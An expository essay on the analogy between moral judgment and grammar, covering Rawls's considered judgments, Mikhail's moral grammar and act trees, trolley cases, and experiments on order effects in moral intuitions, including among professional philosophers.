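# Moral intuitions as data about moral competence: the analogy between moral judgment and grammar

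## Moral judgment compared with grammar

The linguistic analogy in moral philosophy is the idea that researchers can study people's judgments about right and wrong the way linguists study speakers' judgments about sentences. The philosopher John Rawls suggested it in 1971, in a few pages of *A Theory of Justice*. Since the late 1990s, several philosophers and psychologists have built on it a research programme that uses formal rules and large experiments.

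A moral intuition is a judgment about a particular case, made without conscious reasoning. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people who hear this story immediately judge that pushing the man is wrong.

The intuition could be evidence that pushing the man is wrong, much as a witness's report is evidence about an accident. Moral philosophers often use intuitions this way, and count it against a theory if the theory would permit the push. The intuition could also be evidence that the mind of the person who has it contains some principle which, given this story, yields the verdict "wrong". The person's mind could contain such a principle whether or not the push is wrong. An anthropologist who believed that all morality was an illusion could still find out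 which principles the people of a village judge by.

Linguists use judgments as evidence about the person making them, and the success of this method is a large part of the analogy's appeal.

### How linguists use judgments

English speakers can shorten "is" to "'s", so that "Frank is foolish" becomes "Frank's foolish". They accept "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but reject "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", where "'s" is short for "is". The psychologists Hauser, Young and Cushman use this pair to introduce the method in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, and they point out that nobody taught speakers the restriction. Speakers who have to explain it usually say that the rejected sentence just sounds wrong.

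The linguist does not need a better explanation from the speaker. From the pattern of acceptances and rejections, the linguist looks for a rule that sorts sentences in the same way, then tests it on new ones. The rule Hauser and colleagues give is roughly that "'s" is too small a unit of sound to stand alone, so another word must follow it. This fits the sentences about Frank and Joe, but speakers accept "I wonder where Joe is today" and reject "I wonder where Joe's today", although a word does follow the "'s". A better rule is that "is" keeps its full form before a gap, a place where the listener understands a word that the speaker does not pronounce there. In "than Joe is" the missing word is "foolish". In "where Joe is today" it is "where", which has moved to the front. The rule therefore refers to a structure that is absent from the sounds but that speakers must somehow represent in order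 to judge as they do.

According to Harman (2004) in *Why Chomskean Linguistics is Mentalistic*, linguists following Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s to write explicit grammars for parts of English. They tried to leave nothing for the reader to fill in, and found many rules of this sort that earlier grammars had taken for granted and never mentioned.

Chomsky's best-known example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence was new when Chomsky made it up, and it means nothing, yet English speakers recognise it as well formed. They cannot be comparing it with sentences they remember, so they must have a system of knowledge that covers an unlimited number of new cases. Linguists call that system *competence*. *Performance* is what speakers actually say and understand on a particular occasion, which also depends on tiredness, mood, attention and the size of the audience. Someone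 who loses track of a sentence in front of a large crowd still knows English. Judging a sentence is also a kind of performance, so linguists always have to infer competence from judgments that these other factors can affect.

The analogy also depends on a distinction between the principles people use and the principles they can state. Hauser and colleagues illustrate it with baseball. A fielder may be able to say that a fly ball travels in a parabola, but uses different knowledge, which the fielder cannot put into words, to get to the right spot in time. An *operative principle* is one that produces a person's judgments, whether or not the person can state it. An *express principle* is one that the person states when asked to justify a judgment. The two may be the same, but in grammar they rarely are.

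### Rawls's comparison

Rawls introduces the analogy in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*, "Some Remarks about Moral Theory". He begins by assuming that, in normal social circumstances, everyone beyond a certain age who has the necessary intellectual capacity develops a sense of justice, a skill in judging things to be just or unjust and in giving reasons for those judgments. He calls this capacity extraordinarily complex because the number and variety of judgments that a person is ready to make is potentially infinite, an observation Chomsky had already made about sentences.

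Rawls provisionally describes moral philosophy as "the attempt to describe our moral capacity". He asks for a set of principles that, if a person applied them conscientiously and intelligently, together with his or her beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances, would lead to the judgments the person actually makes. A list of those judgments would not count as a description. Later writers call an explicit set of such principles a *moral grammar*, and they call the system of knowledge it describes in the person's mind *moral competence*.

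Rawls finds it useful to compare describing moral judgment with describing people's sense of grammaticalness in their native language, citing the opening pages of Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Linguists look for clearly stated principles that draw the same distinctions as the native speaker, and have learned that these principles "far outrun the ad hoc precepts of our explicit grammatical knowledge". Rawls presumes that the same holds in morals, so that familiar common-sense precepts will not be enough and a correct account may even need fairly sophisticated mathematics.

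Most people think it is permissible to turn a trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it will kill one, but not to push the man off the footbridge to save five. "Do not kill" forbids both acts, and "Bring about the most good" permits both. As Hauser and colleagues observe, neither kind of rule on its own can account for this pattern. People must therefore be using something more complicated than the maxims they usually quote.

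Rawls counted only *considered judgments* as data, meaning those made in conditions where the moral capacity is likely to show itself without distortion. He also thought a survey was unnecessary. He reasoned that a linguist who could describe one person's sense of grammar would know a great deal about the general structure of language, and that an account of one educated person's sense of justice would similarly be a good start on a theory of justice. For the purposes of the book, only the views of the author and the reader count. This is close to the practice of linguists who rely on their own intuitions about sentences, but very different from later experiments with thousands of subjects.

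The idea of describing moral judgment systematically is older than the comparison with grammar. Rawls set it out in a 1951 article and, according to *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (Mikhail, 2011), modeled it on the study of inductive logic. A University of Oslo seminar abstract (2024) lists Adam Smith among those who had already used the notion of a moral "grammar". Of the more precise comparisons that generative linguistics made possible, it lists Robert Nozick's, from 1968, first. Rawls did not go on to collect judgments about cases and write rules for them. Most of *A Theory of Justice* defends two principles for the basic institutions of society by arguing that rational people would choose them if they did not know their own place in that society.

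### From a suggestion to a research programme

Others developed the analogy further. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a comparison between moral and linguistic knowledge in 1977 and returned to it in 1999, when Susan Dwyer published her own version. John Mikhail, now a legal scholar, wrote a doctoral dissertation on Rawls's analogy in 2000. In the book that grew out of this work, Mikhail (2011) asks whether people analyse actions in terms of a moral structure with as little awareness as they analyse speech in terms of grammar. Marc Hauser, a psychologist then at Harvard, explored the question through a public website, the Moral Sense Test, where visitors judged short invented cases.

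These writers added a claim that Rawls's comparison does not require. Chomsky holds that children could not learn a language from the speech around them unless they were born with principles that limit the possible grammars. *Universal moral grammar* is the corresponding hypothesis that humans share an inborn endowment that makes moral grammars learnable and limits the forms they can take. A person could reject this and still use the linguist's method, since a rule learned at school can guide judgment just as much as an inborn one and be just as hard to state. Hauser and colleagues distinguish a strong reading of the analogy, in which language and morality are deeply alike, from a weak one, in which the comparison is a useful source of questions.

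Even on the weak reading, the programme broke with the way psychologists had studied moral development. Jean Piaget and, after him, Lawrence Kohlberg relied mainly on the justifications people gave. In Kohlberg's scheme, which measured express principles, people reached the highest stage if they could defend moral decisions with a principle such as Kant's, that one should never treat people merely as means. Hauser and colleagues compare this to asking a child why one can say "Frank is there" but not "Where Frank's?", and treating the answer as the rule that governs the child's speech.

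A rival account, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made prominent, also rejects stated reasons as the source of moral judgments, but replaces them with emotion. On this account, people feel a flash of disapproval, judge accordingly, and find reasons afterwards. Hauser and colleagues reply that the feeling needs something to respond to. They compare a mother who gratuitously hits her three-year-old son with a three-year-old son who gratuitously hits his mother. Like "John kisses Mary" and "Mary kisses John", the two cases have the same elements in different roles, and people react to them quite differently. Before any feeling or reasoning can single out the first case for condemnation, the mind must work out who did what to whom, with what intention and with what result.

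That argument is persuasive, but it leaves open whether the analysis belongs to a specifically moral system, because people also need to know who did what to whom to follow a football match.

### Four trolley cases

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made the trolley problem famous in the 1960s and 1970s, and other philosophers have added many variants. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented four versions to visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the person named in the story acts, but acting will kill one other person.

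Denise is a passenger on a trolley whose driver has fainted. She can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill the one person standing there.

Frank is on a footbridge over the track, next to a large man wearing a backpack. Only a very heavy weight will stop the trolley, and the man is the only such weight available. Frank can shove him off the bridge into the trolley's path.

Ned is standing beside a switch that will send the trolley onto a side track, which loops back to the main track ahead of the five people. A heavy man is on the side track with his back turned. If the trolley hits him, his body will slow it down enough for the five to escape.

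Oscar is standing beside the same kind of switch. On this loop, a man is standing in front of a heavy object. The trolley will kill the man, but it is the object that will slow the trolley down.

Each time, respondents judge whether it is morally permissible for the person to act. Their answers need not predict what they would do beside a real switch.

Denise and Frank differ in too many ways for comparing them to reveal much about the principle at work. Frank lays hands on his victim, exposes him to a new danger, and needs his body to stop the trolley. Denise touches no one, diverts a danger that already exists, and would still succeed if the side track were empty. Ned and Oscar differ far less. Both throw a switch to divert the same danger, and the numbers of people at risk are equal. But if the man stepped off the loop, Ned's plan would fail and Oscar's would still work. Like "than Joe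 is" and "than Joe's", the two cases differ in one small way, which makes it possible to test whether the judgment changes with it.

Hauser and colleagues regard it as an advantage that people are unlikely to meet any of these situations. Nobody already has a settled opinion about Ned, as many people do about abortion or euthanasia, and an experimenter can change one feature of the story while keeping the rest the same. Linguists invent odd sentences for similar reasons, and vision researchers show people striped patterns that do not occur in nature. However, as the 2007 study acknowledges, such cases explore only a small part of moral psychology. They have little bearing on loyalty, gratitude or fair shares.

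### Psychology, morality and trained models

If someone wrote down principles from which people's considered judgments about such cases follow, those principles would have what Mikhail, borrowing from linguistics, calls *descriptive adequacy*. They might still lack *normative adequacy*, which requires that they be justified and not merely held. This worry is serious for morality but doesn't arise for English grammar, since few people think that English ought to have had a different rule for "'s". Rawls's own writings support both a descriptive and a normative reading of his aim. Mikhail collects many passages in which Rawls describes the aim as an accurate account of the human sense of justice, and quotes a 1975 paper in which Rawls says that moral theorists are "investigating an aspect of human psychology". But Rawls also argues at length that the two principles of justice are the right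 ones. This raises the question of whether the analogy turns moral theory into a branch of psychology.

Developers can train a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text, to give the same verdicts on moral cases that people give. A second question is what such a model would have learned. Suppose it agrees with most people that Denise may turn the trolley and that Frank may not push the man. It might have acquired a principle against using a person as a means, a rule against shoving people, or only a habit of answering "wrong" when the word "shove" appears. All three give the same answers in these two cases. The cases of Ned and Oscar begin to separate them, because a principle about means distinguishes the two men at the switch and a rule about shoving does not. In the same way, "I wonder where Joe's today" separated two rules that had agreed on every sentence before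 it.

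## Which judgments count as data

The cases of Ned and Oscar can distinguish between two rival principles only if people's verdicts on the cases come from the principles they hold. But verdicts can also come from misreading the story, being in a bad temper, or having a brother who works on the railway. A theory of moral competence should not have to account for such verdicts, so anyone building one needs a criterion for excluding them other than their failure to fit the theory.

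The judgments that count as data are Rawls's *considered judgments*. Twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, he set a much stricter standard for them than he did in that book.

### Rawls's conditions

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) first defines a competent judge. Such a judge needs only ordinary intelligence, since Rawls assumes that moral insight is not limited to the brilliant. He must know what an average person knows about the world and the facts of the case. He must be reasonable, which means that he follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He must also understand the interests in conflict, through experience or imagination, and weigh each as carefully as if it were his own.

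These conditions exclude people for being ignorant, dogmatic or unsympathetic, but not for reaching the wrong conclusion. Rawls wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. If he had defined competent judges as people who accept the principle, his argument would have been circular.

He then sets seven conditions on the judgment itself.

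| The judgment must | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| carry no foreseeable penalty for the judge | Fear obstructs justice |
| bring the judge no immediate personal gain | So does partiality |
| concern a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and not very difficult one | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems |
| follow a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned could state their side | Without the facts, a just decision is a matter of luck |
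| feel certain to the judge | Judgments that confuse even the people who make them are less worth studying |
| be stable, so that competent judges decide similar cases alike at other times and places | Nobody should trust a verdict on which competent people disagree |
| not come from the conscious, systematic use of an ethical principle | A verdict that someone derived from a principle cannot test that principle |

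The last condition, that a judgment be intuitive in Rawls's sense, still allows the judge to inquire into the facts at length and even to apply a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises". The condition on real conflicts is much more restrictive. Rawls states that it excludes all judgments on hypothetical cases, so in 1951 he would have excluded every answer that the Moral Sense Test later collected.

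By 1971 Rawls had dropped most of his conditions for counting a moral judgment as data. He still set aside judgments that people made hesitantly, when they were upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain. The person judging also had to have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. But he no longer excluded judgments about hypothetical cases or required other judges to agree.

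The stated purpose of the filter also changes. In 1951 Rawls wanted the judgments most likely to be correct, and he thought agreement with them gave a principle some claim to acceptance. The 1971 definition selects the judgments that best display a moral capacity. A bigot who condemns a mixed marriage calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain may be displaying his moral capacity well. Rawls's 1951 requirements of an open mind and sympathy would probably have excluded him, but a psychologist studying how he judges has good reason to include him.

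Mikhail argues that verdicts on trolley cases qualify as considered judgments. According to Phelan's review of Mikhail's 2011 book, *Elements of Moral Cognition*, the argument rests on their resemblance to judgments of grammaticality. People reach the verdicts immediately, feel certain of them and do not derive them from a rule, and the verdicts are stable and predictable. These features cover three of Rawls's 1951 conditions for considered judgments: certainty, stability and independence from conscious principle, though the stability of the verdicts is doubtful.

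### A sentence that speakers reject

Linguists discount some of the judgments speakers make about sentences. A standard example starts with "The rat died". Adding a clause to say which rat gives "The rat the cat bit died", and adding another to say which cat gives "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". This means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died, but most English speakers reject the sentence when they meet it without preparation.

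The rule that allows "The rat the cat bit died" also allows "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." The rule is that a noun phrase may contain a clause, which may contain another noun phrase. To make the grammar match what speakers say, a linguist would have to add that the rule works once but not twice. Linguists prefer to leave the rule alone and attribute the difficulty to memory. The reader has to hold three subjects in mind before the first verb arrives, then match them to their verbs in reverse order. "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died" is easy to understand, although it reports the same events in as many clauses. Linguists therefore call the harder sentence grammatical but unacceptable.

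The example shows why the theory describes an idealized person. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky takes as the subject of linguistics an ideal speaker-listener who lives in a uniform community, knows its language perfectly, and is unaffected by distraction or memory limits. Only in such a person would performance directly reflect competence. Everyone else's judgments are performance data, and so is any collection of moral verdicts, including the labels that developers use to train a language model.

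A moral counterpart might begin with a principle in Maria's moral competence against using a person as a means. Suppose she reads a two-page version of Ned's story, with six workers, three switches and a quarrel about the timetable. The fact that only the man's body will slow the trolley comes up once, in the middle. Maria says that Ned may throw the switch. A week later she reads a four-sentence version and says that he may not. A theorist who credits Maria with the principle would discount her first answer, because her moral knowledge was the same on both days, but on the first she had lost track of a fact she needed to apply the principle.

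### I-morality

Mikhail calls what Maria had on both days an *I-morality*, after Chomsky's term *I-language*. It is internal, meaning that it is part of a mind, and individual, so two neighbours may have different ones. Mikhail contrasts it with an *E-morality*, an external code that exists independently of any one mind, such as the shared morals of a community.

The "I" also stands for "intensional", a term from logic meaning that how the system reaches its verdicts matters, not only which verdicts it reaches. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, describes a calculator that squares numbers. It might multiply *a* by *a*, or multiply *a* − 1 by *a* + 1 and then add 1. The two procedures always give the same answers. Two people could likewise agree about every case and still have different I-moralities.

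In 1951 Rawls was asking for less than Mikhail does. His principles only had to yield the considered judgments, and he said he was not offering a theory of what causes them. If two sets of principles yielded the same judgments, either would have satisfied him, but Mikhail wants to know which set people have.

Finally, an I-morality is an idealisation. Kürthy compares it to a classroom model skeleton, which has 206 bones and matches no living person exactly. This is why researchers question many people even though they study a system in the individual mind. They are looking for what is common and stable, and one person's answers would mix that with personal quirks.

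The idealisation works best when people mostly agree, as speakers of a language do about most sentences. Phelan objects that people often disagree about trolley cases. In the data that Mikhail uses, 52% of participants thought it impermissible for Ned to throw the switch, and 62% thought it permissible for Oscar. Mikhail takes the majority answer in each case as the considered judgment and uses the contrast to support a principle about using people as means. But a split of 52 to 48 might mean that about half of the participants have one I-morality and half have another, or that most of them have a system that gives no firm answer about Ned. The percentages are compatible with both possibilities, and by the stability condition of 1951 neither answer about Ned would count as considered.

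### Where to draw the line

Nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether it reflects moral competence or some interference. Kürthy gives the example of emotion, whose role in moral judgment is in dispute. Suppose someone condemns Frank purely out of revulsion at the shove. The verdict is good data if revulsion is part of how the moral system works, but if the system works only on causes and intentions, revulsion is a distortion, like the fear Rawls wanted to keep out. The theorist therefore needs at least a rough theory of the competence before deciding which verdicts bear on it.

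Linguists also have to decide which judgments are evidence about grammar, and they sometimes revise those decisions. English speakers accept "a book you should read", but most would reject "a book next week you should read", although "a book that next week you should read" is passable. A grammarian could write a rule against the bad version. Culicover (2013) argues in *English (Zero-)Relatives and the Competence-Performance Distinction* that sentences of this kind break no rule of grammar and are merely hard to process. Speakers' reactions are the same on either account, but on Culicover's they are not evidence of a grammatical rule.

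Mikhail accepts that the classification is partly a theoretical decision. Phelan quotes him as making the "simplifying assumption" that the most common responses are considered judgments. This is legitimate, since every science decides what to treat as interference, but the assumption needs testing along with the grammar.

### Verdicts that depend on the previous case

Hardly anyone thinks the order in which someone reads two stories matters morally, so varying the order is a convenient way to test whether considered judgments reflect a stable competence. If they do, the order should have little effect on them.

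Philosophers call Ned's case the loop case. Thomson devised it to challenge the *doctrine of double effect*, which in its simplest form holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. The man on Ned's loop is a means, so anyone who finds Ned's act permissible has a reason to doubt the doctrine. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2011) found that intuitions about the loop vary with the context in which people consider it. People rated the act less permissible when they had just read about pushing a man than when they had just read about an ordinary switch, according to a later paper, *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* The same case can therefore seem to support or undermine the doctrine, depending on what people read before it.

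Philosophers' moral judgments were no less sensitive to the order of cases than other people's in a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of cases in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. When a case of pushing came before a case of switching, 73% of the philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent. When switching came first, 54% did. The other academics went from 71% to 55% and the non-academics from 68% to 53%. The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers professed. Of those who had read the switch case first, 62% later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had read it second.

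In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read a Switch case and either a Push case or a Drop case, in which a lever drops the victim into the path of a runaway boxcar. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely bad). The researchers told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the story, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

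Switch had an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The other cases changed less, with Push going from 5.5 to 5.2 and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. The share of people who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

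People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer and were less likely overall to rate the two acts the same, but order swayed them just as much. The shifts were no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That gap is larger than for other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be chance. The earlier finding that order affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear, as about 60% endorsed it whichever case they had read first.

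Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit they found the main result surprising, and that others have since confirmed it. The result is especially awkward for the 1971 filter because these participants were presumably calm, had nothing to gain, and had more ability and opportunity to judge well than almost anyone, so it is hard to say whose verdicts would count as considered if theirs do not.

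### Noise, or no competence?

Order effects shift moral judgments in a particular direction, so they are unlike slips of the tongue, which are ordinary noise around a stable competence. Such noise would raise ratings as often as it lowered them, and would average out over a thousand people. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) noticed in earlier studies, and largely confirmed in their own experiment, that order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when the case just before involved an act that people condemn.

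People rank these cases too consistently to be inventing their answers from whatever is in front of them, as they would if there were no competence to find. In the 2015 experiment, only 2% of participants rated Switch as worse than Push or Drop. The order of the cases mostly affected whether people rated Switch as better or the same.

A competence that reliably ranks the two acts but doesn't settle how bad turning the trolley is fits best. People then judge turning the trolley by comparing it with the last thing they read. This would be a real system of knowledge, but a less complete one than Mikhail needs, because his moral grammar is supposed to yield "permissible" or "impermissible" for each case separately. Many people's competence probably does yield such a verdict for pushing, but this is doubtful for the loop, where the majority is narrow and the verdict changes with the context.

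Liao and colleagues conclude that their results undermine the supposed status of intuitions about the loop as evidence. This is a serious problem for philosophers who use the loop to attack a moral principle. The problem is less serious for psychologists, because a shift that follows a pattern is itself a fact about how people judge. Wiegmann and colleagues argue that a complete descriptive theory of morality would have to take account of such a shift.

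### When a theorist may discount a verdict

A defender of moral grammar can always attribute the shifted verdicts to performance rather than competence. Critics can fairly object that if answers that match the grammar confirm it and all others are dismissed as distorted, no answer could count against it. The distinction between competence and performance would then only protect the grammar from the evidence.

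Rawls's 1951 paper gives this charge some support. It allows a principle to override a considered judgment if, on reflection, the judgment rather than the principle seems mistaken. For example, people may blame others for traits those others could not have chosen to be without, then withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a principle they accept. Rawls calls it "desirable, although not essential" to find a convincing reason for the original error, such as a false belief or a narrow bias. Discarding a judgment without explaining it may be acceptable for someone deciding what to believe about blame, but not for someone describing a mind, because the judgment still occurred and something in the mind produced it.

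The better reply to the charge is to require theorists to explain what distorted any verdict they discount. The proposed cause must have other effects that someone can look for. Linguists have ways to test for such effects. Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag, in *Processing effects in linguistic judgment data*, asked people to rate sentences and also measured their reading span, which is how many words a person can remember while reading. If a sentence sounds bad because it overloads memory, people with better memories should rate it higher, and ratings of such sentences did rise with reading span. A better memory should not raise ratings of "I embarrassed he", which is short and easy to understand but ungrammatical.

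Their other test combines two difficulties in one sentence. When both draw on the same limited resource, the rating can fall by more than the sum of the two separate penalties. Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that the two tests can help identify the effects of processing difficulty, except where the difficulty is extreme. The tests also need checking. Another group had found no link between two other memory measures and ratings of a disputed class of bad sentences, and had concluded that processing difficulty did not cause the low ratings. Hofmeister and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that those measures predict ratings of any difficult sentence.

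Explanations of this sort can fail, even for doubly nested clauses like those about the rat. On one popular account, readers run out of memory and forget that the middle verb is still to come. If so, leaving that verb out should make the sentence easier to read. Vasishth (2009) reports experiments in which leaving it out made sentences easier to read in English but harder in German. Memory overload alone could not explain both results, so the paper proposes that readers adapt to the grammar of their own language, which in German regularly puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause.

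The 2015 experiment on philosophers is already a test of this kind. Order effects were no smaller among participants who were less hurried, more familiar with the cases or better trained, which counts against haste, unfamiliarity and lack of training as explanations. The pull of one's first answer explains the effects better. In two other scenarios, a disease outbreak and a nuclear accident, the same participants chose between rescue programmes described by either how many people would be saved or how many would die. Their second choice also moved towards the choice that people typically made under the first wording. The cause may therefore be more general than a rule about means and side effects.

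To test that explanation, a researcher could let a week pass between the Push case and the Switch case, or have people read about the push without giving a verdict on it. If people are adjusting their second answer to fit their first, the shift should shrink in both conditions. It should also be larger in people who do the same when estimating prices or distances. The researcher would have to write these predictions down in advance. If an earlier case distorts the verdict on a later one, the researcher would also have to exclude verdicts on Push that follow Switch, even where they agree with the grammar. If the shift were just as large after a week and in people who had given no first verdict, the explanation would be wrong, and a theory of the grammar would have to account for the shift.

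## A moral grammar worked through step by step

Nobody can tell whether a verdict fits the moral grammar until someone has written the grammar down. Mikhail attempted this in a 2007 article, *Universal Moral Grammar*, and at greater length in *Elements of Moral Cognition*. He aimed for rules that derive the verdict "permissible" or "impermissible" from a short story like Ned's and leave as little as possible to the judgment of whoever applies them.

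### Why rules and not a list

The reason to expect such rules is the number of judgments people can make. In Phelan's reconstruction, the argument follows the linguists' reasoning that a finite mind cannot store a verdict on every new sentence, so it must contain something like a recipe for building sentences from a limited stock of words and patterns. People can also judge an unlimited number of new acts. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, gives the example of someone who has never heard of elder abuse. On hearing of a case, this person immediately judges it wrong, and hearing of other cases is unlikely to change that judgment.

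Mikhail calls this the *argument for moral grammar*. It is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how poor the other explanations are. It rules out the idea that people have memorised a list of verdicts. But people could also judge any number of new cases by comparing them with remembered ones, or by relying on a feeling of alarm. To show that people use rules, a theorist has to find rules that predict the detailed pattern of their verdicts.

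In the lecture slides *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, Mikhail (2017) adopts three levels of explanation from the vision scientist David Marr. The top level, a computational theory, specifies what information a mind must represent and what it must work out. The lower two describe the procedure the mind uses and the tissue that carries it out. Mikhail's model belongs mainly to the top level. Its steps come in a fixed order because each depends on the one before. For example, nobody can tell whether a blow was a means to something without knowing what the blow caused. The model does not predict how long each step takes or where in the brain it happens.

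### What the story leaves out

Frank's story mentions a footbridge, a trolley, a large man with a backpack and five people in danger. The words "battery", "means" and "side effect" do not occur in it. According to Mikhail, people's verdicts nevertheless depend on whether Frank commits a battery and whether the battery is a means or a side effect. Mikhail's name for this gap is the *poverty of the perceptual stimulus*: the story contains too little to explain the verdict, so the mind must supply the rest. (The better-known "poverty of the stimulus" argument concerns what children have to learn from.)

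People do not notice themselves supplying it. One participant in Mikhail's early experiments accepted throwing a switch but rejected throwing a man, although the result was the same, and commented, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario".

The model has three parts. *Conversion rules* turn the story into a *structural description*, which sets out what the person did, what it caused and what it was for. *Deontic rules*, which cover duty and permission, then forbid or allow the act under that description.

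### The deontic rules

Mikhail takes the central prohibition from the law of torts, which deals with wrongs that people can sue over. *Battery* is harmful or offensive contact with another person without that person's consent. Martin reports that the rule forbids causing such contact either purposely or knowingly. Denise does not want the trolley to hit the man on the side track, but she knows that it will, so the prohibition covers her as well as Frank. A grammar with only this rule would forbid all four acts.

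A similar rule forbids intentional killing. The *rescue principle* forbids letting serious harm happen when one could easily prevent it without serious personal risk and without breaking another fundamental rule. Martin illustrates it with Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but would get muddy clothes. Mikhail suggests there may be further rules, including one that permits deliberate harm when it could save a very large number of people.

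The *principle of double effect* provides the exception that Denise needs. In Mikhail's version, an act that the other rules forbid is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The person does not directly intend the forbidden act, in this case the battery.
- The person directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- No morally preferable alternative is available.

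Turning the trolley onto the side track would break the condition about outweighing if six people stood there, and the condition about alternatives if Denise could send it down an empty third track instead. If she turned it because she recognised the man and wanted him dead, she would break both conditions about intention.

Early versions of Mikhail's model relied on a summary by the legal scholar William Prosser, which defines battery as contact that the victim has not permitted and the law does not excuse. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, points out that this definition doesn't require the contact to be harmful or to result from something the person did rather than failed to do. The revised account, which follows a later legal definition, has three basic elements: an act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, and the harmful contact that results. Consent and legal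 privilege become defences, which come up only after someone has established these elements.

The change also helps the model avoid circularity. If "battery" meant unjustified contact, an observer would have to know whether Denise was justified before deciding whether the prohibition covered her, which would make the principle of double effect redundant.

### Building a description of what Denise did

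The structural description is an *act tree*. The person's actions form the trunk, which leads up to the goal, and side effects branch off the trunk. Mikhail draws one for a bystander who turns a train from a switch beside the track. Denise's case has the same structure, except that she is on board the train. The conversion rules build the tree in five stages.

**Temporal structure.** This step puts the events in the order they happen, whatever order the story tells them in. Denise throws the switch, and the trolley turns away from the five people. It later hits the man on the side track, and he dies.

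The next step is to work out the causal structure, using background knowledge such as what a trolley does to a person it hits. Throwing the switch turns the trolley, and the turn has two separate results. It takes the five people out of danger, and it sends the trolley into the man. Hitting him does not help the five, who are already safe.

**Moral structure.** Effects now receive the labels "good" and "bad". A death is bad, and preventing something bad is good.

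**Intentional structure.** The causal links do not show what Denise is trying to do, because the same turn of the trolley saves five people and kills one. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) describes a student who raises a hand to answer a question and in the process makes a small breeze and hits someone who has just stood up. Onlookers see immediately which of these effects the student intended, though the movement is consistent with intending any of them. Mikhail proposes that people apply a *presumption of innocence*, assuming without evidence to the contrary that a person is pursuing the good effect and not the bad one. Denise's goal is therefore to save the five. Whatever brings that about is a means, and any other effect she knows of is a side effect. Throwing the switch and turning the trolley are thus means, while hitting the man and killing him are side effects.

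**Deontic structure.** The last stage picks out the events that are wrongs in the legal sense. Hitting the man is battery and killing him is homicide.

The deontic rules can now apply. Denise knowingly commits a battery, which the grammar forbids unless the principle of double effect makes an exception. The principle makes her act permissible because the battery and the death are both side effects, she intends only the rescue, five lives outweigh one, and her only alternative is to let the five die.

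### Two assumptions about Denise's mind

Levine and colleagues tested the presumption of innocence on a case like Denise's, in which a man called Hank throws the switch. One group of participants read nothing about Hank's motive. When asked why he threw the switch, 59 of 60 chose "to save the five men" over "to kill the one man". In another group, which read that he meant to save the five, 53 of 54 gave the same answer. Levine and colleagues note that the story itself may have helped, because someone who wanted people dead could have left the switch alone, but the result is still close to what the model requires.

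The 55 participants in a third group read that Hank wanted to kill the man. His act is then impermissible under the principle of double effect, but 27 of them judged it permissible. Some participants may not have believed what they read, since 18 of the 55 still said that Hank was trying to save the five. Even if all 18 were among those who approved, at least nine people thought that Hank was trying to kill the man and that he was permitted to throw the switch. They seem to have judged the act without regard to the motive, which Mikhail's rules do not allow for.

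In *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, Demont (2013) also objects to the presumption on philosophical grounds, arguing that if pursuing good is an innate instinct, evildoers must have defective instincts, and society ought to treat them rather than punish them. This seems to misunderstand the presumption, which is a default guess about a stranger that an onlooker abandons when the evidence contradicts it. It implies nothing about what is wrong with people who turn out to be malicious.

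Phelan finds a more serious gap in the model's account of what a person knows. On Mikhail's provisional definition, a person knowingly does one thing by doing another if the two acts are different, one comes before the other, and the earlier one results in the later one. Phelan imagines Sam, who hits a ball off a tee for the first time and breaks the neighbour's window. Sam meets the definition, but nobody would say that he knowingly broke the window. Mikhail avoids the problem by assuming that the people in the trolley stories know all the effects described. This is harmless in Denise's case, since anyone can see what a trolley will do, but in most real accidents and quarrels much of the moral question is what the person knew, and the model has no rule for determining that.

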